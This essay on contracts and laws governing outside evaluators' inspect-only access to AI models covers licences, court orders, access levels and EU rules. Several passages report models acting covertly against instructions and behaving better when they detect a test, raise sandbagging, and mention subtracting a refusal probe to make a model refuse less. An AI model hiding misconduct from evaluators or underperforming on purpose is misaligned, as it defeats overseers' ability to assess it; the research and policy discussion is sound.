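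A fine-tuned copy of Gemma is plainly a modification. A small model trained to imitate Gemma's answers is also a derivative under Google's terms, although it contains none of Gemma's weights. A probe is harder to classify. It does not perform similarly to Gemma, so it isn't a derivative on the same grounds as the imitating model, but a lawyer could still call it a work "based on Gemma". This matters little to Gemma's users, because they may make derivatives as long as they follow Google's conditions, such as labelling modified files and passing on the use restrictions. In an inspect-only contract, similar wording could decide whether an auditor may train a probe at all.

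Meta attaches a lighter condition, which is only a naming rule. Under its *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, anyone who uses the model or its outputs to train another model, and then distributes that model, must begin its name with "Llama". Meta used the same clause for Llama 3.2. Henderson and Lemley (2025) compare such terms in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* and show that the Llama 3 licence even makes users the owners of their modifications. In August 2026, Meta dropped its own licence for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model distilled from its larger Muse. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), the model uses Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits modification.

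Version 4.0 of the Creative Commons "no derivatives" licence expressly lets people adapt a work for themselves and forbids only sharing the result. Creative Commons wrote the licence for texts, images and similar works, but a developer can attach it to weights. An evaluator could then fine-tune the model without breaching the licence, provided they kept the result private. The licence also restricts only acts for which copyright law requires permission, and copyright may not cover weights.

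Commercial terms for hosted models tend to restrict inspection. The terms that Henderson and Lemley survey include bans on reverse engineering and on using outputs to train competing models. A ban on reverse engineering forbids people to work out how a model functions, which is the purpose of an inspection. An evaluator who signs a special agreement but works through an ordinary account may have accepted both sets of terms, so the agreement should state that it overrides the standard terms.

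None of these texts grants inspection while refusing modification, so the parties to an inspect-only agreement have to write that distinction themselves.

### Two wordings and six cases

A developer might first draft a narrow clause stating that the auditor "shall not alter the weights". To cover adapters too, the developer might prefer a broad clause stating that the auditor "shall not create any model derived from the weights, activations or outputs". The table shows how both clauses apply to six things an auditor might do.

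| Case | "Shall not alter the weights" | "Shall not create any model derived from the weights, activations or outputs" |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a copy | Forbidden only if the rule covers copies | Forbidden |
| Client-held adapter | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Activation editing | Allowed | Unclear: depends on whether an edited run counts as a new model |
| Probe | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Compressing the weights to lower precision | Forbidden only if the rule covers copies | Forbidden |
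| Distillation | Allowed | Forbidden |

An auditor who fine-tunes a copy can argue under the narrow wording that the file the developer supplied is unchanged. Adding "or any copy of them" closes that gap but leaves a larger one, because the auditor may still attach an adapter or train an imitation. The amended rule also forbids compression, which is usually harmless. Because the rule covers only stored numbers, it can forbid a small change in behaviour and allow a larger one. For an input of 3, rounding a weight from 2.9 to 3 moves the output from 8.7 to 9, and the rule forbids this because the stored number changes. Attaching an adapter that adds 0.9 to a weight of 2 moves the output from 6 to 8.7, but the rule allows it because the stored number stays the same.

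Auditors may need to compress a large model to run it. At four bits per weight, for example, a model with 70 billion weights fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor. The developer could spare auditors from altering the weights by supplying the compressed version itself, as Meta does for the public in the repository that contains its *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026). Auditors would then have to repeat some tests on the original, because rounding the weights can change a model's answers.

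The broad wording prohibits the adapter and the imitation, but also much of an auditor's ordinary work. Probes and sparse autoencoders are models trained on activations. An evaluator who trains a small classifier to grade thousands of answers has created a model derived from outputs, and a strict reader could say the same of a statistician who fits a curve to the test scores. An auditor who signed this clause could do little more than look at the activations they had paid to access.

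Google's phrase about performing "similarly to Gemma" suggests a solution, because it defines the new model by its purpose. A similar clause could forbid the auditor to create or run any version of the model that gives different outputs from the supplied one, or to train any other model to imitate it. The first half covers fine-tuned copies and adapters, and the second covers distillation. The clause would allow a probe that only reads activations. It would still forbid activation editing and compression, so the contract needs a list of exceptions, such as edits that end with the run and one agreed method of compression. The contract should also state that a written prompt does not create a new version.

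Even with this wording, the developer cannot tell from a probe's file whether the auditor will use it to read the model's activations or to change them. A linear probe for a layer with 4,096 activations consists of 4,096 numbers, and so does a steering vector for the same layer. An auditor who trains a probe to recognise refusals may be able to subtract the probe's weights from the activations and make the model refuse less. The contract therefore has to govern how the auditor uses the numbers.

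### What courts have ordered

Developers rarely publish their agreements with evaluators, but copyright lawsuits against AI companies have produced public rules for inspecting confidential material. The company has to show the material to its opponents' experts, and a protective order limits what the experts may do with it.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) contains rules on source code for lawsuits by the Authors Guild and other writers against OpenAI and Microsoft. The main ones are as follows.

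- The company puts the code on a computer with no network connection, at its own offices, its lawyers' offices or another agreed place.
- Only the other side's outside lawyers and up to three outside experts may examine it, and they may not bring phones, cameras or other devices into the room.
- They may take notes but may not copy any line of code into them. Names of functions and variables are allowed.
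- They may request printouts, but of no more than 50 consecutive pages.
- They may ask the company to install software for analysing the code, and it may not unreasonably refuse.
- The company may watch them from outside the room, but only to make sure that nobody records, copies or transmits the code without permission.

None of the rules on source code mentions altering it, and a ban is hardly needed, because changing a line of code on an isolated computer harms nobody. If the computer held a model instead, the experts could ask for a standard neural-network toolkit and fine-tune the model in the room, which some developers would want to prevent.

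The same arrangement has become common for other AI secrets. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that the court in the *New York Times* case against OpenAI allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room without an internet connection. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that the parties in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* agreed on a similar protocol for training data in September 2024, and that a magistrate judge adopted it. Sterne Kessler's *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* notes that litigants have since borrowed this protocol for other cases.

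It is less clear whether such orders cover weights. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a group of artists is suing companies that made or used an image generator. The artists wanted to define source code as human-readable instructions in a programming language, which would leave out a file of numbers. The companies wanted a definition that also covers formulas, specifications and schematics that describe software in detail. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on ESI Protocol; Protective Order; Deposition Protocol* (2025) adopted the companies' version, which is close to the one in the New York order. Neither definition mentions weights. The California judge dealt with "Model Data" separately and told the parties to discuss how the companies should produce it, given its size, structure and format.

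The 50-page limit, which was written for code, would protect a model's weights far better than it would prevent someone from leaving with the means to alter the model's behaviour. At 500 numbers per page, a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would fill more than 33,000 pages, but a probe or steering vector for the same layer would fit on about nine.

The *Andersen* case also shows how a court treats knowledge that an expert cannot hand back. The artists wanted to share the companies' most confidential material with Ben Zhao, a computer scientist whose tools interfere with AI models. internetcases, a legal blog, reports that the court refused to allow this in July 2025. The court accepted that Zhao was a respected academic and not a competitor, but reasoned that he was still developing such tools and that what he learned might unintentionally influence his work. The artists could also find other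 experts, and the court in a related case had approved one of his former students. The *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) left that decision in place.

A developer could use that argument against many of the best evaluators, because people who are good at finding a model's weaknesses usually build tools for exploiting them. An inspect-only agreement should therefore specify which later work, if any, an evaluator must give up.

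### The other terms to settle

Besides defining modification, the parties have to agree on permitted computations, copies, ownership, publication, logging, deletion and remedies.

Permission to "inspect" leaves open whether the auditor may run a backward pass, which a cautious lawyer might regard as training. The contract can avoid this dispute by allowing forward and backward passes, the recording of activations and gradients, and the training of separate models that only read them. It can then forbid any step that writes to the weights or feeds trained values back into a run. It should state whether a change that the auditor later reverses counts as a modification. The auditor will also think of new methods during the work. For these, the contract can use the procedure in the New York order, which requires the inspecting side to supply the software it wants at least seven days ahead and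 the other side to have a good reason to refuse it.

The agreement should state how many copies of the weights may exist and on which machines, including backups and compressed versions. It should also cover stored activations, because enough of them can reveal the weights. A very strict limit can give the developer too much control over the audit. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case, Meta proposed to allow the plaintiffs five paper copies of source code and to make any further copies itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the plan. It found the limit unnecessary because the plaintiffs already had to record who inspected the code and keep the copies locked up. It also worried that Meta would become involved in the plaintiffs' work with their experts.

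Existing terms differ widely on who owns what a user has trained. Llama 3's users own their modifications. Google's cloud customers have sole use of the Google models they fine-tune, but Google owns the rights in them, according to a copy of its terms in *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*. AI vendors' contracts often reserve to the vendor every right they do not expressly give the customer, according to *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026). Under such a clause, the developer could own a probe that the contract doesn't mention, and could use it to train the next model until the probe no longer detected anything. A reasonable division would let the auditor own the probe and the code that trained it, but treat the probe's weights as confidential because they contain information about the model. The New York order similarly protects anything "copied or extracted from" the protected material.

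*Publication.* An evaluator needs to be able to publish unwelcome findings, and a developer needs to keep its architecture and any instructions for removing safeguards unpublished. The agreement could give the developer a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to request the removal of specified secrets, and have a neutral person decide disputed requests. If the developer has a general right of approval, readers cannot tell whether unfavourable findings were removed from a favourable report. Under the New York order's rule on notes, an expert may write down the name of a function. Similarly, an auditor could be allowed to publish which layer a probe read, but not the values in that layer.

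A complete log of the auditor's activity helps to prove a breach but also exposes the auditor's tests. Standard services can be even less private. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, human reviewers may read what users of the unpaid service send and receive. The parties could log the type and time of every operation and encrypt the prompts, so that the developer can see an attempted weight update but not the prompt that came before it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists further measures from other industries, including accounts that expire at a set time and duties divided among several people. The paper also recommends that evaluators receive only the information their role requires.

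*Deletion.* If Google ends a Gemma licence for a breach, the user must delete Gemma and every Model Derivative. Under the New York order, recipients must destroy copies of source code once they no longer reasonably need them. An inspect-only agreement also has to name activations, probes, steering vectors and compressed copies, since the parties may otherwise disagree about which of them are copies of the model.

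The power to end access at once is a strong remedy for cheating, but a developer can use it just as effectively against criticism. The contract could allow the developer to suspend access immediately if it suspects a breach, but require a neutral decision within a few days and let the auditor keep and publish any findings made before the suspension. Damages are harder to set. If an auditor fine-tunes a copy, runs it for an afternoon and deletes it, the developer may have no measurable loss. The parties can agree on a sum in advance, but American courts generally refuse to enforce one that looks like a punishment instead of a reasonable estimate of the loss.

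### Would a court enforce the promise?

A software company can often sue for copyright infringement when a customer breaks its licence. Henderson and Lemley doubt that an AI company could do the same for its weights. American copyright law requires a human author, and although developers choose the data and the training method, an automatic process sets each weight. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and this may exclude weights, which serve to turn inputs into outputs. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about Canadian and European law. McCabe, who spent twenty years negotiating technology contracts, agrees that weights are functional, and he traces the exclusion to an 1879 Supreme Court decision that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system did not cover the system.

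If a developer did have a copyright, its legal claim would depend on the form of the promise. Henderson and Lemley explain that American courts distinguish conditions, which limit the copyright permission itself, from covenants, which are separate promises. Breaking a condition can be infringement, while breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract. A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, so a developer without a copyright may have no claim against a stranger who obtains an altered copy from the evaluator.

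Federal copyright law can override state-law claims, including contract claims, that amount to copyright under another name, though American courts differ in how readily they find that it does. A promise not to make derivative models closely resembles the right copyright gives authors to control derivative works. McCabe calls the assets that companies secure through such promises "contractual derivatives". He wants courts to examine contracts more closely when they give a company exclusive control over something copyright law has deliberately left unowned, but not to strike down all contractual derivatives.

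Both works are mainly about standard terms that companies present to millions of customers. A negotiated agreement with one evaluator should be easier to defend, because the evaluator had a chance to object, accepted the limit for a stated purpose, and received secret material in return. The agreement also leaves everyone else free to build what they like.

Trade-secret law probably gives the developer a better claim, as long as the weights are secret. American federal law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. It covers use as well as disclosure, so an evaluator who had a duty to limit their use of the weights and then trained a copy could be liable even if they never disclosed the copy. Confidentiality clauses, logs and locked rooms help show that the developer took reasonable measures. The claim is not available for Llama or Gemma, whose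 weights anyone can obtain.

The law on distillation is less certain, because trade-secret law allows reverse engineering. legallayer argues in *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* that this freedom belongs to someone who owns a product, not to someone who uses a model under terms that forbid imitating it. On this view, extraction is closer to theft the more clearly the user agreed not to do it and the more carefully they hid it. This is a commentator's argument, not a ruling. It would be stronger against an evaluator who had signed a specific promise than against an ordinary customer.

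When Henderson and Lemley wrote, AI companies had suspended some accounts for breaching these terms, but none had sued for damages or an injunction. Henderson and Lemley suspect the companies doubted they would win. They also warn that such terms discourage honest research even if no court enforces them, because a careful university lawyer may tell a researcher to obey a clause that a judge would reject.

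The developer also has to find out about the breach. Technical checks can miss a second copy, so the developer may have to rely on a report from one of the evaluator's colleagues, or notice that the evaluator has published a score the original model cannot reach. The New York order requires anyone who discovers that they have improperly disclosed protected material to notify its owner and try to retrieve the copies. An inspect-only agreement could extend this duty to accidental modification, such as a script that updates the weights by mistake. Evaluators are more likely to report such accidents if doing so does not automatically end their access.

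### What financial auditing relies on

Financial auditors in the United States work under similar restrictions, which depend heavily on promises. They see figures that could move a company's share price, and nothing physically stops them from trading on them. Audit firms train their staff in confidentiality and put non-disclosure clauses in contracts, and a letter of engagement sets the terms for each client. Public rules back these contracts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board makes registered firms follow common standards, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act limits conflicts of interest, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can act against auditors who exploit clients' information. A firm that loses its registration can no longer audit any listed company, so a breach can cost it far more than the client could recover in court.

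Sarbanes-Oxley gives auditors a form of inspect-only access. A listed company's auditor may not keep the company's books. The auditor can read the ledger, recalculate any figure and ask for a correction, but the company has to make the entry. The rule is meant to stop auditors from checking their own work. An AI evaluator who retrained a model and then certified the result would have the same conflict of interest.

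The comparison with financial auditing fails for altered copies. A ledger with changed numbers is useless to anyone who knows it is false, but a fine-tuned copy of a model still works and may be more dangerous than the original. Financial auditing has therefore never needed a rule about what auditors do with their copies beyond keeping them confidential, so AI developers have no such rule to borrow. They can borrow the idea of penalties that reach beyond a single contract. Developers that object to outside evaluators on security grounds already accept some risk from their own employees, who handle the weights every day and whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

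American financial auditors must keep their working papers for seven years so that others can review how they reached their opinion. If an AI evaluator deletes everything, this protects the model but leaves nobody able to check the report. The evaluator could keep the prompts, code, scores and a hash of the weights, and delete the weights and stored activations. Someone who later disputed a finding would need the model again, so the agreement should require the developer to preserve the audited version for as long as the evaluator keeps these records.

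## What access do standards and laws give evaluators?

Most evaluators have no legal right to inspect a model's internals or to train it. They get only the access a developer agrees to give, which is usually limited to sending prompts and reading the answers. The main exception is European law, which since August 2026 has allowed the European Commission to enforce demands for access to a model, including its weights. Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use that power, so it doesn't directly help an independent evaluator working by agreement with a developer.

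### Three access levels

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed a common three-level scale for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time to do the work.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Prompts and outputs, the model's written reasoning, versions without refusals, safety filters that can be switched off | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens | Adds full access to activations and gradients, and fine-tuning with the evaluator's own error measure |
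| Information | Minimal, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its own tests | Comprehensive, such as the make-up of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

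Each level includes everything in the levels below it, so an auditor who can read every activation and gradient but isn't allowed to do any training doesn't qualify for AL2, which requires fine-tuning. A report that gave only the level would put this auditor at AL1, with evaluators who had only sent prompts, even though the auditor has some of the most sensitive access on the scale. The auditor would also fall short of AL3's "full access" to activations, which means being able to change the model's internal states as well as view them.

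The paper is not entirely consistent about whether grey-box access includes reading a model's activations. Its general list of methods counts both observing activations and fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access. Its requirements for AL2, which it describes as grey-box, include fine-tuning but not observing activations. An evaluator at AL2 may therefore fine-tune a model without reading any of its internals, much like a customer of a commercial fine-tuning service.

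This order makes sense if the levels follow what companies have already done. OpenAI had sold fine-tuning on customers' own data, but no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, according to Charnock and colleagues. They also warn that activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct a model's parameters. A developer that mainly fears theft could therefore grant the levels in order. If it is more afraid of altered versions of its model, it would want to grant part of AL3 before AL2.

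Evaluators can use the scale and still describe access that falls between its levels. Charnock and colleagues call the levels descriptive and invite companies and evaluators to pick from the underlying list of methods. An evaluator with inspect-only access could write "AL1, plus activations and gradients, no training", which is clumsier than a single number but shows readers which tests were possible.

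Brundage and colleagues instead grade audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve, using four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they can rule out that the company deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones, and consider the top two not yet feasible. This kind of scale suits inspect-only access better because it doesn't tie permission to read more of a model's internals to permission to do more training. But a single audit could deserve different grades for different questions. For example, an auditor who had read the deployed model's activations but never trained it might have good evidence about how it behaves with users and poor evidence about what it could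 do after fine-tuning.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and further duties on those whose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that could spread through the European market. The Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties, but companies may comply by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

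The Code deals with internals and fine-tuning in different appendices. According to a summary of Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, a company that has signed the Code must have qualified independent evaluators assess its model for systemic risk. A company is exempt if the model is demonstrably as safe as a comparable one, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. The company must give evaluators "adequate access", for example to activations, gradients, logits (the raw scores from which a model computes token probabilities), the model's written reasoning, and the version of the model with the fewest safety measures.

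Fine-tuning appears in the Code's Appendix 3.2, on elicitation. Companies must use methods that are at least state of the art, make it unlikely that a model underperforms or deceives its testers, and match what people who wanted to misuse the model could do. Another Future of Life Institute (2025) summary lists fine-tuning as an example, along with better prompts, extra tools and more computing time. Because this rule concerns the quality of the evaluation, a company could argue that it complies by fine-tuning the model itself and showing outsiders the results. Evaluators can therefore claim access to inspect a model more easily than access to fine-tune it, since the Code includes fine-tuning as a method that somebody should use where needed.

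Neither access to a model's internals nor permission to change its weights is an unconditional right, because the lists give examples of what may be adequate or appropriate. Readers already disagree about what the lists require. The Future of Life Institute's summary presents activations and gradients as things a company provides to outside evaluators. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wrote the policy paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) with AVERI. The paper reads Appendix 3.4 as defining adequate access for *in-house* evaluators and asks for guidelines on what outside evaluators should get.

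Charnock and colleagues match their levels to the Code's three standards for "appropriate" access. In their view, AL1 corresponds to best practice and is the minimum, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to "more innovative" methods beyond it. This puts full access to activations and gradients beyond the state of the art, even though the Code gives them as examples of adequate access. Charnock and colleagues probably judged the state of the art by what outsiders had publicly received, although developers' own staff had been reading activations for years. They acknowledge that companies may provide more than is publicly known and that the Code leaves room for disagreement. They also note that following best practice or the state of the art isn't necessarily enough to comply.

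The Code's wording is fairly favourable to a company that wants to allow inspection and forbid training. The company could offer activations, gradients and a version with few safety measures, and do the fine-tuning itself. Its position is weakest under Appendix 3.2, because if outsiders suspect that the model underperforms on purpose, the company would have to explain why tests without fine-tuning by those outsiders were still good enough.

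### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 in 2025 as a set of "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so the amount of access depends on the question. Prompts may be all an evaluator needs to count how many biology questions a model answers correctly, but there is a good case for reading activations to find out whether the model internally registers that it is being tested, since its answers may not reveal this.

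The Forum is more specific about fine-tuning and recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model if its users can. Casper and colleagues argue for fine-tuning in audits for the same reason, that evaluators should test what others will be able to do. A developer that keeps its weights secret and offers no fine-tuning could follow this recommendation and still refuse to let evaluators train its model. But it might fail the general test of sufficient access if the evaluation was about hidden abilities.

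AEF-1 also recommends that evaluators receive, where relevant, the system prompt, information about the training process and data, the developer's own test results, and known vulnerabilities. A developer can share all of these without giving evaluators access to the model itself.

### The Commission's power to evaluate models

The AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers than any voluntary standard gives an evaluator. *Article 92* lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is meeting its obligations, if the provider's documents are not enough. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover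 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act itself mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code would not get an evaluator very far, because the code that runs a model is useless without the weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, fills this gap. Its Article 2 says that access may include:

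- APIs and internal access
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model"
- all levels of access that the provider gives its own employees.

The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

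Article 2 doesn't mention fine-tuning. The closest it comes is the phrase about modifying the system state, which most naturally refers to editing activations, since they are part of the system's state during a run. A provider could argue that the phrase doesn't cover weights, because they normally stay the same from one run to the next. The Commission could reply that someone who receives the weights on their own machine can train them unless the conditions of access forbid it. It could also reply that some employees at any company that trains models can fine-tune them, so access equal to theirs would include fine-tuning.

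Access must suit the objectives of the evaluation, which limits what the Commission can demand. If the Commission wanted to know whether the deployed model gives dangerous advice to ordinary users, a provider could reasonably object to a demand to retrain it. The objection would be much weaker if the Commission were investigating how easily someone could restore a suppressed ability. Providers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. An interface that returned activations but blocked every weight update would be acceptable for the first investigation but probably not for the second.

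Developers may also be unable to rely on logging, which they would normally use to help enforce a no-modification rule. The Commission may require the provider to disable logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Without the log, the provider is less likely to notice that an expert trained a copy. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supported this provision on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, because a provider that watches the tests could adapt its model to them. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft went further and would have let the Commission demand that providers "disable and remove" such logging.

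Uuk also asked the Commission to state that its powers cover versions of a model both with and without safety measures. Article 2 of the final text doesn't mention versions. Its references to employees' access and to all "elements" of the model that the evaluation needs may be enough to cover both, but a provider could dispute this more easily than under the wording Uuk wanted. Uuk also wanted evaluation periods to be in proportion to a model's complexity and risk. Article 2 sets a deadline for the provider to grant access but no minimum evaluation period.

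The regulation sets some of the terms for appointed experts that a private contract would otherwise set. They must keep sensitive information confidential, have adequate security and declare their interests, and the Commission can dismiss them if their security or independence fails. Article 3 also requires them to maintain the "integrity" of the sensitive information they receive, which in information security usually means that nobody alters the data without authorisation. An expert who overwrote the only copy of the weights would plainly break that duty, but one who trained a second copy and left the first intact probably would not. A provider that wants to prevent such training therefore needs the Commission to prohibit it in the conditions of access.

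### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider

A company that modifies another company's model can become a provider under the AI Act, with legal duties of its own. Under the indicative threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Its duties cover only the modification, so it would have to document the data it added, for example, but not the data used to train the original.

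Evaluators are far below this threshold. For a given model, training computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. The heaviest attack in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments used about 0.06 percent as many tokens as the original training, so it would have needed about 600 times more to reach a third of the original computation.

Outsiders often don't know how much computation the original took. In that case, the guidelines substitute a third of a fixed figure. For a model with systemic risk, the figure is the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a third of which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, it is the guidelines' own threshold of 10²³, a third of which is about 3.3 × 10²². Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. An evaluator who fully fine-tunes a 70-billion-weight model once on 128 examples of 500 tokens each therefore uses

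6 × 70,000,000,000 × 64,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations

which is more than 100 million times below the higher figure.

An evaluator who fine-tunes a temporary copy of a model would be unlikely to take on a provider's duties, even if the fine-tuning exceeded the computation threshold. Those duties apply to anyone who places a model on the European market, and an evaluator who deletes the copy after the test has not supplied it to anyone. This could change if the evaluator published the copy or offered it as a product, though the fine-tuning would still have to exceed the threshold.

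The threshold measures how much effort goes into changing a model, so it is a poor guide to what a developer fears from the altered model. Che and colleagues restored suppressed knowledge with 16 or fewer updates, too few to make anyone a provider. A contract that used the legal definition of a modified model would therefore allow nearly all the fine-tuning that an inspect-only agreement is supposed to prevent.

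### American state laws

American state laws have so far focused on what developers must disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. The law gives those evaluators no right to read activations or train the model, and a developer could comply by reporting that an outsider sent prompts for a week.

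A law that requires a company to hire an auditor, such as Illinois's SB 315, does not necessarily require the company to open its model to that auditor. Auditors can check much of a company's conduct, such as whether it ran the tests it promised, by reading its records and interviewing its staff. Whether they also need access to the model's internals depends on which claims the law requires them to verify. If they must verify that a model lacks some dangerous ability, they again have to choose between inspecting the model and fine-tuning it.

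Apollo Research argues that shallow access could undermine SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules, because the assessments these laws rely on may be wrong if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. It suggests that governments could also set access standards as customers, through the evaluation frameworks that the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act provides for. A government that buys a model for high-stakes work can make deep testing a condition of the purchase, whether or not a regulator has the power to demand it.

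### What evaluators have received

In practice, evaluators usually get less access than even AL1 describes. The Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. With so little time, evaluators are mostly limited to existing tests and prompts, and would struggle to design a study of a model's internals even if they had permission.

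Evaluators have received more access in some areas. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, could read GPT-5's written reasoning, and OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, the filters' scores, and details of known weaknesses. These arrangements let outsiders study how a model's safeguards work without training the model, and the institutes could look inside the filters, which most evaluators see only from the outside.

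Uuk uses METR's earlier evaluation of OpenAI's o3 to argue for access to weights and infrastructure. METR warned that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results. Uuk concludes that nobody could have detected deliberate underperformance without access to the model's internal reasoning. But Charnock and colleagues count written reasoning as black-box access, and METR received it for GPT-5. The o3 case is therefore good evidence for letting evaluators see a model's reasoning but weaker evidence for giving them its weights.

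Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. What these evaluators can do depends on the permissions they receive. An evaluator with a researcher's normal account could train a copy of a model, while one with access only to meetings and documents could not read activations or change weights. To let an evaluator inspect a model without changing it, the company would have to provide an account that can run the research tools but not the training tools.

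All these arrangements are hard to compare because there is no common vocabulary. RUSI, a British security think tank, held a meeting of about 40 experts from AI companies, evaluation organisations and other bodies. Its report on the meeting, *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, notes that there is still no shared operational definition of access or of appropriate safeguards. Tlaie and Farrell contrast this with nuclear energy, where international guidelines and national regulators coordinate safety standards.

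### Why evaluators ask for more

The most pressing argument for deeper access is that models increasingly recognise tests. In an experiment on o3, Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often the model took covert actions against its instructions. When the researchers deleted passages in which the model reasoned that it was being tested, the rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. The model behaved better when it thought it was being tested, so an ordinary test would have underestimated how often it acts covertly.

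In that experiment, the researchers had to edit the text of the model's reasoning partway through an answer, which a standard interface doesn't allow. They didn't change any weights. A contract that forbids altered runs could permit the experiment if it exempts changes to text, but the exemption would have to cover the model's own text as well as the evaluator's prompts.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. Using probes and a tool that puts activations into words, Anthropic found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5 percent of cases for its Mythos Preview model, compared with 0.8 percent in which the model mentioned it. These figures are Anthropic's own and depend on tools that can misidentify what they detect. Outsiders who see only text cannot repeat the measurement or check how often the tools are wrong.

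Apollo Research therefore asks for several kinds of access. Only one of them involves changing weights.

| What Apollo Research asks for | What the evaluator does | Compatible with inspect-only access? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw written reasoning | Reads text | Yes |
| Versions with fewer safety measures | Sends prompts to a model the developer has altered | Yes |
| Intermediate activations | Reads internals | Yes |
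| A switch that suppresses test awareness | Turns on an edit the developer has prepared | Yes, if the agreement allows that edit |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model | No |

The switch would let outsiders use a method Anthropic has applied to Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. When Anthropic suppressed internal directions associated with test awareness, certain kinds of misconduct increased somewhat. A developer could offer this as a fixed option without letting evaluators write their own vectors into the model. Evaluators would then have to trust that the developer had chosen the right direction, since the wrong one might leave the model's test awareness intact and produce a falsely reassuring result.

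Apollo Research also wants outside evaluators to get access equivalent to what a company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it or that something else works as well. If a company's staff had fine-tuned the model for a test, the company would have to justify barring outsiders from fine-tuning it for the same test. Apollo Research has an obvious interest here, since it does such evaluations for a living, but the rule is easy to apply because it depends only on what the company has already done.

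### Why developers set limits

Developers have reasons to refuse access beyond the risks that outsiders will reconstruct the weights or leak ways around the safeguards. An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues add that alarming results could damage a company's reputation. That gives the company a real motive to refuse access, though it is a poor justification.

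The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, describes outside assessments as a complement to the companies' own, for use "where appropriate". It says outside assessments can confirm a company's findings, add independence and supply missing expertise. On this view, the developer decides which questions need an outsider and grants access accordingly. Evaluators who want to test what the developer has overlooked need broader permission at the start, because they can't say in advance what they will find.

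Staff time is another constraint. Company employees have to set up accounts, answer questions and review what information leaves the company, often in the last weeks before a release. A longer evaluation can delay that release, and the model may change while outsiders are still testing an earlier version. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated contact person and standard procedures, so that the two sides wouldn't have to renegotiate every term. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, with interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers and with confidentiality agreements to cover the remaining risks.

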